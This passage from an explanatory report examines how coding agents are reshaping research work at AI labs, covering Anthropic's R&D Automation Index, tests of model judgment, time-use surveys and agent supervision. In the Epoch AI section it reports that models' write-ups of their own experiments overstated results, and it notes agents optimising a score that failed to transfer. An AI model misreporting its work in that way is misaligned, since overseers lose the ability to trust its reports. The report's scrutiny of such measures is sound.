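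Other statements are mostly promotion or opinion. Venkat Venkataramani, a vice-president at OpenAI, told LeadDev that "there are easily 1,000x engineers now" and that there might one day be engineers a thousand times more productive still. He was speaking of engineers in general, and 1,000x is far above any measured increase in output. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads Google AI Studio, argues in Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind’s Logan Kilpatrick* that coding already feels like a narrow form of superintelligence. His claim is about what models can do and gives little information about how he or his colleagues spend their time.

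In Anthropic's 2025 interviews, one staff member expected to become accountable for the work of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". Another thought people would spend more time reaching agreement with one another while AI handled the implementation.

### Colleagues and mentoring

By August 2025, many Anthropic staff took their questions to Claude first. One employee said they asked far more questions than before and took 80–90% of them to Claude. Another relied on their team 80% less but still went to colleagues for the remaining 20%, which they called crucial. About half of the staff reported no change in how their teams worked together.

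Staff who had noticed a change disagreed about whether it was good. Some were glad not to have to take up a colleague's time. Others disliked hearing "have you asked Claude?" when they wanted to talk to a person. A senior engineer found it sad that junior staff came with fewer questions, but thought they got better answers and learned faster. Senior staff teach less as a result, and junior staff have fewer chances to get to know them.

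OpenAI's records are consistent with these accounts and don't rely on anyone's memory. Several of its teams held office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Attendance declined during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions so that it could work on other improvements. Researchers also posted less often in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over those questions. The company presents this as the removal of a bottleneck.

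In 2026, Anthropic quoted an employee as saying that work used to depend on "a gift economy of small favors", such as helping someone get a script running. The employee said each favour left a small debt and made people more aware of one another. Asking Claude is faster and creates no debt, but the employee called each of these exchanges "a lost bid for human collaboration".

Although staff ask each other fewer small questions, the median Anthropic employee spent 20% more time in meetings in 2026 than a year earlier, according to *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). The company was also growing quickly, which may account for some of the increase. But the figure is consistent with one engineer's 2025 prediction that people would take technical questions to Claude and still meet to agree on plans.

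### Enjoyment and loss

Whether staff welcomed the change depended largely on what they had liked about programming. One engineer in the 2025 study had expected to feel scared or bored by this point and was excited instead. They had thought they enjoyed writing code, but found that they enjoyed what the code let them do. Another liked working with Claude because they could give it pickier feedback than they could give a person.

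Others had enjoyed the coding itself. A programmer of 25 years called it "the end of an era for me" and said that feeling competent at coding was central to their job satisfaction. Another found a day of prompting Claude much less fulfilling than putting on some music and building something alone. A third missed the concentration of tidying up code by hand but would "gladly give that up" for the gain in productivity.

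Some developers outside the labs have found the new work exhausting. Nolan reported that Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer, described suddenly falling asleep after long sessions with coding agents. Yegge argued that the tools tempt people into workloads they cannot sustain.

By May 2026, some of the unease among Anthropic staff had shifted from losing coding work to what was left for people to do. One employee said that on days when everything worked, they felt "nothing I do matters", because the automated work was better and faster than theirs. They also said that when everything broke, they could not explain why and realised they had lost track of what they had been doing.

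## Which parts of research do people still decide?

People at the leading labs still choose which problems to work on and decide what counts as a good result. Coding agents do most of the work between those two steps, and during 2026 they also began to make some of the smaller choices, such as what to try after an experiment fails. Staff give much the same account of which decisions they still make themselves.

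### Anthropic's R&D Automation Index

In September 2026, Anthropic published the R&D Automation Index, an estimate of how much of its AI R&D Claude carries out. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents the index as a way for the public to follow how far AI is building its own next version. The index uses a six-level scale from Epoch AI, which IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) compares to the levels for self-driving cars. The table applies the scale to the sparse attention project, with invented examples.

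| Level | Meaning | Example | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No AI involvement | A researcher rewrites the attention code by hand | under 10% for levels 0–2 together |
| 1–2 | AI assists | A researcher asks a model to explain an error message | (included above) |
| 3 | AI collaborates | A researcher and an agent take turns writing and correcting the code | about 64–74% |
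| 4 | AI leads | An agent works out why the model does badly on long texts, and a researcher supervises | 26% |
| 5 | Full autonomy | An agent notices the problem and fixes it with nobody involved | 0% |

Anthropic reported the shares for levels 4 and 5 and a total of more than 90% for levels 3 to 5. The other shares were calculated from these by subtraction. Claude led less than 1% of the work in February, and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, a Reuters report, gives 1% for March, so nearly all of the rise came in five months.

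To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents. According to IT之家, the company sorted these tasks into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest. Claude then investigated how staff do each kind of task and how much AI contributes. A separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

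Claude therefore supplied most of the evidence about its own role and also judged it. Two versions of the same model may share blind spots, which makes the second a weak check on the first. Written records may also favour the agents. An agent leaves a log of every command it runs, but a researcher who drops an idea after a conversation at lunch may leave no record. A judge that reads only the records would miss the researcher's decision.

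Most of the work is at level 3 ("collaborates"), so small errors in separating it from "leads" can noticeably change the share of work that Claude is said to lead. If the judge rated one in ten of the true level 3 tasks a level too high, Claude would lead about 19% of the work rather than 26%. A judge that was too strict would have the opposite effect. But a judge that was equally generous in February and August could not make a flat trend look like a rise from under 1% to 26%, so the direction of change is more reliable than the exact share.

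The index also depends on how much weight each task gets. If every category counted equally, tidying a chart would move the index as much as choosing the design of the next model. METR's evaluators, who examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff over about 11 weeks, looked at the most important work separately. They understood that AI could not yet make "highly significant and fully autonomous contributions" to the central parts of model training (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

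In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of Anthropic's post, 박정환 (2026) writes that to check the index, outsiders would need a method that several companies share and a test of the judge by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic plans to give independent evaluators from several organisations about as much access as its own risk assessment teams have, and to let them monitor measures like this one.

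Google's closest figure covers code changes rather than research tasks. In October 2026, 88% of its code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, leaving about 12% that needed neither. Whether Google is ahead of or behind Anthropic depends on what Google means by steering. At level 4 of Anthropic's index, a person still gives instructions and supervises. If Google counts that as steering, its 12% corresponds to level 5, where Anthropic reported nothing. Otherwise, the 12% is closer to Anthropic's 26%. Code changes also include routine jobs, such as updating a software library, that need no research judgment.

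At OpenAI, researchers still had to intervene in more than half of the longer tasks that agents completed. Much of that work therefore seems closer to collaboration than to autonomy.

### Who plans and who executes

Unlike the figures above, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) separates decisions about what to do from decisions about how to do it. It covers Claude Code users in general rather than lab staff, and draws on about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

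In sessions with Claude, users made on average about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done) and about 20% of the execution decisions (which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run). To produce these figures, a model read each session, listed the meaningful decisions and attributed each one to Claude or to the user.

Claude did more between messages when it made more of the planning decisions. Each user message led to about 10 actions by Claude on average. The average was about 16 in sessions where Claude made more than 80% of the planning decisions, and about 8 in sessions where the user made more than 80% of the execution decisions.

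Users who knew the subject of the task got more out of Claude. A typical message from a novice led to about five actions and 600 words of output, compared with 12 actions and 3,200 words for an expert. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if the user got what they wanted and there was hard evidence of it, such as code that passed its tests. Novices had verified successes in 15% of sessions, and people with intermediate knowledge or better in 28–33%. Programming for a living mattered less. In sessions that produced code, the verified success rate was 34% for people in software jobs and 29% for people in other jobs.

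These comparisons suggest that knowing what to ask for matters more than knowing how to code it. But the model that rated expertise worked from the same transcripts as the models that rated success. Its ratings depended partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a session that went well could make its user look more expert. Anthropic compared only sessions of similar kind, value and subject, which rules out some other explanations but not this one.

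The 70% figure probably overstates how much planning people do across all uses of Claude Code. The analysis leaves out non-interactive use, where nobody is there to send Claude messages, and Anthropic says this is a substantial share of activity. Many of the planning decisions are also small by a lab's standards. Telling Claude to add a search box to a website counts as planning, as does choosing a research question.

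### Tests of execution

Models now outperform skilled people on some research tasks where someone else has set the goal and a computer can check the result. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a fixed set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again.

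In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Engineers have already worked for years to remove waste from the programs that train large models, which leaves much less to remove, so labs do not train those models 52 times as fast. A researcher given a month might also get well past the human figure of 4 times. The comparison between models is more reliable because each was given the same starting code and the same checks.

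Scores on other tests of execution have risen similarly. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce the results of a published paper using the paper's code and data. AI systems scored about 20% in 2024 and close to the maximum fifteen months later.

Anthropic's own records include sessions on harder problems, where the engineer isn't sure in advance what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of these sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. This evidence is weaker than the speed test because a Claude judge decided which sessions had succeeded, and the mix of problems changed from month to month. In these sessions, too, a person had picked the problem.

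### Tests of judgment

Anthropic tested Claude models' judgment about what to do next, a decision researchers make many times a day. It used Claude Code sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers were investigating open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. In each session, it found a point where the researcher chose a direction that led the work astray before it recovered. It showed the models only the work up to that point and asked them for a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, then judged whether the model's or the researcher's next step was better.

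Across 129 such moments, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Anthropic then repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been a strong one, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

The two results differ so much because of how Anthropic selected the moments. In the first set, the researcher was already known to have gone wrong, so a model could win by suggesting almost anything sensible. Similarly, a club chess player shown only positions where a grandmaster blundered would often find a better move, but would still lose nearly every game against the grandmaster.

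A rough calculation combines the two sets. If one in ten of a researcher's steps is a detour and the rest are strong, Mythos Preview would have the better suggestion about 24% of the time, assuming it does better on 64% of detours and about 20% of strong steps. To reach 50%, more than two-thirds of the researcher's steps would have to be detours. The calculation leaves out steps of middling quality and applies the 20% to Mythos Preview, although Anthropic gives that figure for the models in general.

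Models could score low on strong moments even if their advice was good, because a suggestion that matched the researcher's step would give the judge no reason to rate it better. Hindsight also affects both sets. The judge had information about how the researcher's step turned out, but not about where the model's suggestion would have led. This would favor the model when the researcher's step was a failed detour, and the researcher when it was a strong step that worked.

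Anthropic ran the second set to check whether the judge preferred answers from AI, and the 20% result makes that unlikely. It uses the first set to compare each model with the next, not to claim that its models have better judgment than its researchers. The selection matters less for that comparison because every model faced the same 129 moments. The rise from 51% to 64% amounts to about 17 moments, and with a sample of this size each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain.

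Models have done worse when they had to decide what was worth making. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR evaluated public models on work relevant to AI research. One task was to design new tests of AI systems, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, models graded philosophical arguments less well than people did. Meanwhile, the length of the checkable tasks that models could complete kept growing exponentially.

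Designing a useful test is close to what researchers mean by taste, because it requires knowing what the field hasn't measured yet and why that matters. However, METR's staff judged whether the designs were useful for their own work, and another organisation might have found some of them useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended ones, but he said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

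### Whole research projects

Experiments that have agents run a whole project test both execution and judgment. The best result for agents came in April 2026, when Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety called weak-to-strong supervision. The problem is whether a weaker model can reliably train a stronger one. It stands in for a future in which people would have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

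The project had a built-in score, which was how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. If the supervisor were 60% accurate and the strong model trained on correct answers were 80% accurate, a method that brought the strong model to 70% would have closed half the gap.

People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, then had no meaningful part in the agents' work. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran every experiment, and shared findings with one another. They recovered 97% of the performance gap, while two human researchers recovered about 23% in roughly a week. In the invented example, that is the difference between 79.4% and 64.6% accuracy.

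The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing. If the two researchers worked ordinary weeks, the agents had about ten times as many hours, though they could work in parallel. A lab that can afford the computing may not care about the difference. More seriously, the result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic releases. The agents may have found methods that suited the small models in the test, as often happens when researchers optimise for one score. Noticing that a high score does not answer the original question is part of research taste, and in this project people still did that.

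Epoch AI set a harder target in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) and got a much worse result. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method, so their results are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

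The choice of human baseline partly explains the contrast with the weak-to-strong project. Anthropic compared its agents with two people who had a week, while Epoch AI compared models with a method already known to work, and researchers had presumably tried and dropped many others. Choosing a human success favours people, just as choosing cases where people had taken detours favoured the models in the next-step test. A fairer comparison might give several researchers the same budget without telling them the answer. Some of them would probably also achieve 15% of the gain, or none.

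In Epoch AI's test, the models' write-ups of their own work overstated the results. A researcher who relied on those write-ups would have pursued an approach that barely worked, so someone still had to examine the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions from unpublished projects, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers behind the original projects objected to the research and rejected both results. Two projects are too few to estimate how often agents would fail. Although people who have spent months on a question may be hard to satisfy with a different answer, these researchers were also the people best placed to see what was wrong.

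### Will research taste stay human?

Anthropic says that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose goals, in both research and engineering, and calls research taste an area of human advantage "for now". People disagree about how long this advantage will last and how much it matters.

The main reason to expect people to keep making these decisions is the way models learn. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. A computer can check within seconds whether a program passes its tests, so a model can practise millions of times. Newsroom America notes that the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction. A lab may need months and a lot of computing to learn whether such a choice was right. The experiments fit this explanation fairly well,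 since agents did best where they had a fixed score to improve and worst where people had to judge whether the output was good. Epoch AI's test is an exception, because the models there had a measurable target and still fell far short.

An Anthropic employee quoted in May 2026 said the human advantage is "seeing the bigger picture and thinking beyond the confines of the immediate task". Anthropic accepts that today's training methods may never produce that ability. It also thinks it unlikely, but possible, that more computing power and data cannot produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, and that developing it would take a new idea.

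Anthropic, however, argues that taste may be another skill that models lack at first and later acquire, as they did with explaining why a joke is funny. Models learned to explain jokes well even though a computer cannot easily score the explanations, which weakens the claim that an ability must be easy to score before a model can have it. Models' improvement on the next-step test is the most direct evidence for Anthropic's view. Chan and Huamani also report that Anthropic's researchers told METR of significant "signs of life", implying that models could soon contribute autonomously to the most important parts of training.

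The analogy with jokes is limited because models could learn from a vast number of jokes that people had already explained, while research choices are poorly recorded. Papers report the direction that worked and rarely the ones the team considered and dropped. A lab whose agents log every experiment, including failures, will gradually build a better record, so this obstacle may shrink.

Anthropic also argues that research taste matters less than researchers think. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents are good at. A lab that can test fifty versions of sparse attention in a day has less need for someone who can guess which one will work best.

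Trying many ideas instead of choosing carefully among them works for small experiments. It works badly for a training run that occupies much of a lab's computing power for months, because the lab can't do many of those. Choosing well also still matters at Anthropic, where staff now produce far more ideas, tools and initiatives than the company can pursue. Somebody has to turn most of them down, and each poor choice uses computing power that a better idea could have used.

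On the evidence so far, the part of research taste that AI is taking over fastest is picking the next step in an investigation someone else has started. Models are getting better at this, though they still rarely improve on a researcher who is doing well. There is much weaker evidence that they can choose what to investigate or judge whether to believe the result. The failures came from public models available in 2026, and a year earlier Claude would have scored like an ordinary engineer on the speed test, so the failures are better evidence about who decides now than about who will decide in 2028.

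CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes in *When AI Builds AI* that existing evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to predict how the automation of AI R&D will develop. Most of what outsiders know about this automation comes from information that companies release voluntarily, which CSET calls patchy.

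## Where do the hours saved on coding go?

Anthropic could not tell from its August 2025 survey what staff did with the time they saved by using Claude. They might have spent it on more engineering, on other parts of their jobs, on instructing Claude and checking its output, or outside work. Evidence from 2026 suggests that much of the saved time goes into more work, including work that nobody would have done by hand, but how much goes to each use is uncertain.

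### Less time per task, more tasks

Staff in the survey rated how Claude had changed the time they spent on each kind of task and the amount they produced. For almost every kind, they reported on average spending slightly less time and producing considerably more. Each rating covered a whole category of work, such as debugging, so a person who fixes each bug in half the time can still spend nearly as long on debugging because they fix almost twice as many.

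An engineer can even become faster at everything and save no hours at all, as in this invented example of two working weeks:

| Task | Before Claude | With Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing bugs | 10 bugs at 1.2 hours each: 12 hours | 22 bugs at 0.5 hours each: 11 hours |
| Building features | 4 features at 4 hours each: 16 hours | 10 features at 1.5 hours each: 15 hours |
| Running experiments | 3 experiments at 4 hours each: 12 hours | 7 experiments at 1.5 hours each: 10.5 hours |
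| Building a tool for viewing results | none | 1 tool: 3.5 hours |
| Total | 40 hours | 40 hours |

The engineer spends a little less time on each of the old kinds of task, gets more than twice as much of each done, and spends the remaining 3.5 hours building a tool they would not have built before. The second week's bugs, features and experiments would have taken about 94 hours at the old speed. The engineer could truthfully say that Claude saved 58 hours that week, even though they worked just as long.

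*The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analysed a survey of staff at JetBrains, a company of about 2,600 people that makes software development tools. Technical staff said that a coding agent had saved them time in the past week in 91% of their evaluations, with a median of 10 hours. That is a quarter of a normal working week, but the survey doesn't show that anyone worked fewer hours.

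Anthropic's later research gives better evidence that people used the saved time to do more of their existing jobs. Wilmers and colleagues followed the same Anthropic employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. The company also closed more sales per salesperson and processed more contracts. Because the study followed the same people, hiring more productive staff can't explain the rise in their output, but they might have produced more anyway as they gained experience.

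### People who spend more time than before

Answers about time in Anthropic's 2025 survey clustered at opposite ends of the scale, and some people spent significantly more time on tasks when they used Claude. A small average saving can result from large changes in both directions. For example, if 70 people spend 20% less time on debugging and 30 people spend 30% more, the average falls by 5%.

Staff described spending some of the extra time debugging and cleaning up Claude's code. One used the phrase "vibe code myself into a corner" for letting Claude write code without following it closely until they got stuck. Others needed longer to understand code they had not written. In an experiment, outside developers spent 9% of their time cleaning up AI code, according to *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026). Their tool was much less capable than current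 agents, and they used it interactively rather than leaving it to work alone, so the figure is a poor guide to how long lab staff spend fixing AI code today.

Other staff spent longer on tasks because Claude made them worth continuing. One said it helped them keep going with tasks they would previously have abandoned immediately. Another tested code more thoroughly and spent more time exploring unfamiliar codebases. This extra time looks the same in a table of hours as time lost to repairing bad code, although the person may have been glad to spend it.

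Anthropic suggests that the people who saved time chose tasks whose results they could check quickly, while the others were repairing code or working in areas where Claude needed more guidance. This explanation fits the interviews, but the company did not test it.

### Work that would not otherwise have been done

Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have happened without Claude. Examples included larger versions of existing projects, interactive data dashboards, documentation, tests, and exploratory work that would not have been worth doing by hand. Some said Claude also made it easier to start, which helped them overcome procrastination and take on more problems.

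Staff used Claude in about 60% of their work, so the new work made up roughly 16% of everything they did. That would be about six and a half hours of a 40-hour week if they estimated these shares in hours. They may instead have estimated them by number of tasks or by output, and an agent can produce a lot in an hour.

METR (2026) studied 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of its technical staff in January 2026. To check the method, one person reviewed eight of their own code changes and judged that they would not have made three and a half of them without AI. Those three and a half would have taken about 47% of the time needed to make all eight by hand. This is one person's work, but it suggests that the work people add because of AI can be large when measured by the time it would have taken by hand, even if it takes up little of their day.

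Kwa has seen colleagues at METR diagram every dependency between the tasks in a project, and redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. Lab staff probably do similar things, since METR's researchers also run experiments on AI models, though they do not train frontier models.

JetBrains staff gave 44 substantive descriptions of work they had done only because they had an agent. Of these, 36% involved an unfamiliar codebase, programming language or subject, 25% involved tasks that people would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else, and 23% were prototypes or experiments. Only one described work that would have happened anyway, just more slowly.

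When Agarwal and colleagues looked at what value the week's tasks had created, 59% of answers included "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Some of those experiments will lead to something later and some will not, as in research without agents.

Agents can save workers a lot of time without adding as much value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers and asked separately about time saved and value created, because people with AI may choose different tasks. Suppose an agent lets a researcher build a dashboard in one hour instead of ten. If the dashboard is only slightly useful, that hour may have been worth no more than an hour of ordinary work. Some developers in one of METR's experiments said that with agents they attempted different types of tasks that suited AI's strengths (METR, 2026). Every estimate of what a fixed staff can produce depends on how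 much it discounts the less valuable work.

### Small fixes and the 800 API errors

Some of the new work is repairs that teams used to postpone. Anthropic classified 8.6% of its staff's Claude Code tasks in August 2025 as "papercut fixes", small improvements to things that annoy people or slow them down. These included adding a command-line shortcut, building tools for viewing performance and reorganising messy code.

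The 8.6% is a share of tasks, not hours. It also overlaps with the 27%, because a papercut fix may be work that nobody would otherwise have done, so adding the two figures would count some work twice. These fixes could save time later. If a two-hour fix saves ten people three minutes each a day, it saves as much time as it took within four working days.

In Anthropic's largest published example of this kind of work, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 to reduce a class of errors in an API, an interface that programs use to send requests to one another. Anthropic reports that these errors became a thousand times rarer. The engineer who oversaw Claude estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years.

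Anthropic has not published the calculation behind that estimate. Four years is about 1,000 working days, or one and a quarter days for each of the 800 fixes. That is believable for someone who has to learn unfamiliar code for each fix, which is the reason Anthropic gives for why fixing other people's bugs is slow. But the estimate comes from one person who knew how well the project had turned out. It also assumes that a person would have made the fixes one by one, as Claude did, whereas an engineer facing that many might have looked for a single change that made many of them unnecessary.

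Anthropic presents the project as work that would not have happened without Claude, so the four years are also not time that anyone saved. Overseeing it took some of an engineer's time, but Anthropic does not give the number of hours.

Epoch AI estimated how long work on OpenAI's Codex would have taken without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of the days on which the 41 core contributors added code contained work that would have taken more than 24 hours, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

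### Extra experiments

Researchers can also use the time to test more ideas, as Anthropic's pre-training team did in 2025. The company treats these extra experiments as work the team would not otherwise have had the time or skills to do. It does not say how many experiments the team added or whether any improved a model.

Researchers who run more experiments have more results to analyse. Suppose each experiment takes four hours to code and two hours to analyse. In 18 hours, a researcher can complete three, spending 12 hours on coding and 6 on analysis. If an agent cuts the coding to one hour per experiment, the researcher can complete six in the same time, spending 6 hours on coding and 12 on analysis. The researcher spends six fewer hours coding and uses them to analyse the three extra experiments.

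An Anthropic employee quoted in May 2026 said that people have ideas and models can "implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. If models also evaluate the results, the researcher in this example would spend less time on analysis and could run even more experiments, until computing power or good ideas ran out.

One team at OpenAI stopped holding office hours for failing experiments and spent the time on other improvements.

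### Directing several agents

Researchers who run several agents at once spend less time waiting. While one agent trains a small model, a researcher can give instructions to a second and read the results of a third. The researcher finishes more in a day but has fewer breaks in which to do nothing or think about something else.

In METR's transcripts from January 2026, the person with the largest estimated time savings ran an average of at least 2.3 main agents at a time, not counting the helpers those agents started. The other six people averaged between 1.05 and 1.5. METR could not show that running more agents caused the larger savings. It also warned that the additional tasks might be worth less, since people presumably do their most important task first.

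By August 2026, interactive agents at Anthropic were working six hours for every hour worked by employees, according to Wilmers and colleagues. The company's researchers concluded that human attention had become the limit on what agents could produce. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that 80% of delays in Claude sessions happened because an agent was waiting for a person.

Answering agents faster is not necessarily better. Hochstein points out that Anthropic's researchers do not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. A researcher who leaves four agents waiting while thinking about a strange result may be using the hour better than one who keeps all four running.

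Some of the time saved on coding goes to the "meta-work" of monitoring agents, which nobody had to do when people wrote the code themselves. Checking what the agents produce also takes up some of it.

### Choosing among more ideas

Anthropic's staff also have more to decide, because with agents they produce more ideas than the company can pursue, in engineering and elsewhere. When a proposal took a month to try, a team considered few, and many were dropped because nobody had time to write a first version. Once anyone can build a working version in an afternoon, colleagues have to review it and decide whether to continue.

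Deciding on proposals can take a lot of time even if each decision is quick. If five people spend an hour discussing each proposal, a rise from 10 proposals a month to 30 adds 100 person-hours of discussion a month. Anthropic has not published how long its staff spend on such decisions. These discussions may account for part of the 20% rise in the median employee's meeting time.

### What studies of working time show

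Very little of this evidence measures working time directly. Among the lab evidence, the meeting figure comes closest, because Anthropic's researchers had access to staff calendars. Calendars record meetings well, but they do not show whether the rest of the day went into writing instructions, reading code or thinking. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents write, but the estimate does not show how long they actually spend reading it.

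Studies outside the labs mostly rely on people's own estimates. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026), 21 developers estimated that they spent 29% of a normal week writing code, 17% in meetings, 14% debugging and 10% running tests. Microsoft's developers reported spending only 11% of their time coding in 2024, but the difference does not show that AI increased coding's share, because the two studies asked different people and divided up the work differently.

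Surveys also disagree about how much time people save. *Knowledge Activation* reports that its respondents saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, or about 6.5% of a 40-hour week. It also cites a 2025 JetBrains survey in which nearly nine in ten developers saved at least an hour a week and one in five saved eight hours or more. In another 2025 survey, of about 5,000 people, the median respondent spent two hours a day working with AI tools. Most of these people probably used weaker tools than lab staff have now, and used them less, so the figures likely understate how much time agents save at the labs.

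A more recent study by Agarwal and colleagues includes records of what people did. They followed 404 JetBrains engineers for five weeks in June, July and August 2026, comparing the number of tokens each used with the number of changes they saved to the codebase. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they saved only about 10% more changes. Up to about two-fifths of token use did not vary with the number of changes.

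Some of that agent use may have been wasted time. Nearly half of the respondents who described how they had lost time mentioned wrong or poor output from the agent. But technical staff reported using agents for something other than coding in 89% of evaluations, most often to analyse data, develop ideas or research a topic. The median saving was 3 hours for people who used an agent only for coding and 10 hours for those who also used it for at least two other activities. The extra activities may not have caused the difference, because people who find more uses for an agent may be better at using one.

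Saving one person time can also create work for somebody else. More than half of the JetBrains staff who answered the question had handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated, and they spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on it. Team leads handled such material more often than others. The survey's figures for time saved don't subtract these hours, so adding up everyone's savings would overstate how much time the company gained.

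JetBrains resembles an AI lab in that its staff are skilled programmers and some of them build AI tools. But its engineers work on large, established products rather than training frontier models, and they don't have to wait for scarce chips to run an experiment. The finding that people use agents for much more than coding probably applies to the labs, but the number of hours saved may not.

### Longer or more tiring days

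There is less evidence on whether people work longer hours. Anthropic's 2025 study did not establish whether staff spent any of the saved time outside work, and the main findings of its 2026 study give no figure for total working hours. Greater output per person could therefore come partly from longer days.

The JetBrains data gives some indication of how intensely people work. In weeks when engineers used more tokens than their output would predict, 31% of their agents' activity fell in sessions longer than two hours, against 18% in other weeks. The engineers may not have been concentrating throughout these sessions, because an agent can keep working while its user is away.

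Among technical staff who used the agents, 31% said the agents increased their mental effort and 51% said the agents reduced it. Their answers were almost unrelated to how many hours they said they had saved. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Lab staff may find the work more tiring because they often run more agents than JetBrains engineers probably do, but no comparable figures exist for them.

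### A proposal to track researchers' time

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues proposed filling this gap directly with what they nicknamed "AI-powered Toggl", after a time-tracking app. Labs would run software that uses AI to recognise what researchers are doing from the contents of their screens. They would then report the median and mean share of time researchers spend on each activity, and how those shares change.

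They suggest two groups of activities:

- **Primary R&D:** writing and debugging code, designing experiments, running and monitoring them, analysing results, reading research papers, designing systems, setting up infrastructure, and meetings.
- **Interaction with AI:** instructing coding agents, reviewing what they produce, and debugging their behaviour or output.

A large shift of time from the first group to the second would be strong evidence that AI was automating research. The measure would also show how much time people spend overseeing AI. Chan and colleagues note that researchers could spend the saved hours supervising agents more carefully, or making AI more capable, which could increase the need for supervision.

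The proposal has several weaknesses, many of which Chan and colleagues point out. Time spent on a task is a poor measure of how much someone achieved. Averages are hard to interpret when they combine senior and junior staff or people working on different kinds of problem. A change in the company's priorities could move people from coding to analysis even if AI played no part. Screen-monitoring software cannot measure mental effort or detect when a researcher solves a problem on a walk.

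The two groups can also overlap. A researcher who asks an agent to suggest three experiments is both designing experiments and instructing an agent, so the result depends on which label the software assigns. Someone supervising four agents may be doing four kinds of work in the same ten minutes. Labs would have to agree on rules for such cases before anyone could compare their figures.

Chan and colleagues rate the idea as moderately feasible. Somebody would have to build the software, and staff might object to an employer recording their screens. They also see a low to moderate risk that a detailed breakdown could reveal a company's research priorities to competitors.

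No leading lab appears to publish data on how its researchers spend their time. Anthropic released three measures of AI development in September 2026, covering how much research AI carries out, how well people oversee the company's agents, and how the company divides its computing power. OpenAI has published the share of agents' tokens that goes to each research activity, which describes the agents' work rather than the researchers' time. Google DeepMind has released little about its researchers' working days.

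Labs may know more than they publish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's evaluators saw staffing data and employee surveys at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's assessment to avoid helping other developers. The public account therefore leaves unclear whether Anthropic tracks how its researchers spend their time.

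Such data would help show how much time researchers now spend coding. Kwa assumes that Anthropic's researchers spent half their time coding before agents arrived. From the eightfold rise in code, he calculates that they could now spend from 17% to 83% of their time on it, depending on how well extra code can substitute for other work.

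## Can people review the work as fast as agents produce it?

People at the leading labs cannot keep up with agents' code if they read it as carefully as they once read each other's. Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all describe pressure on reviewers. The companies have responded mainly by having AI check changes first and giving people less to read.

### What a reviewer does

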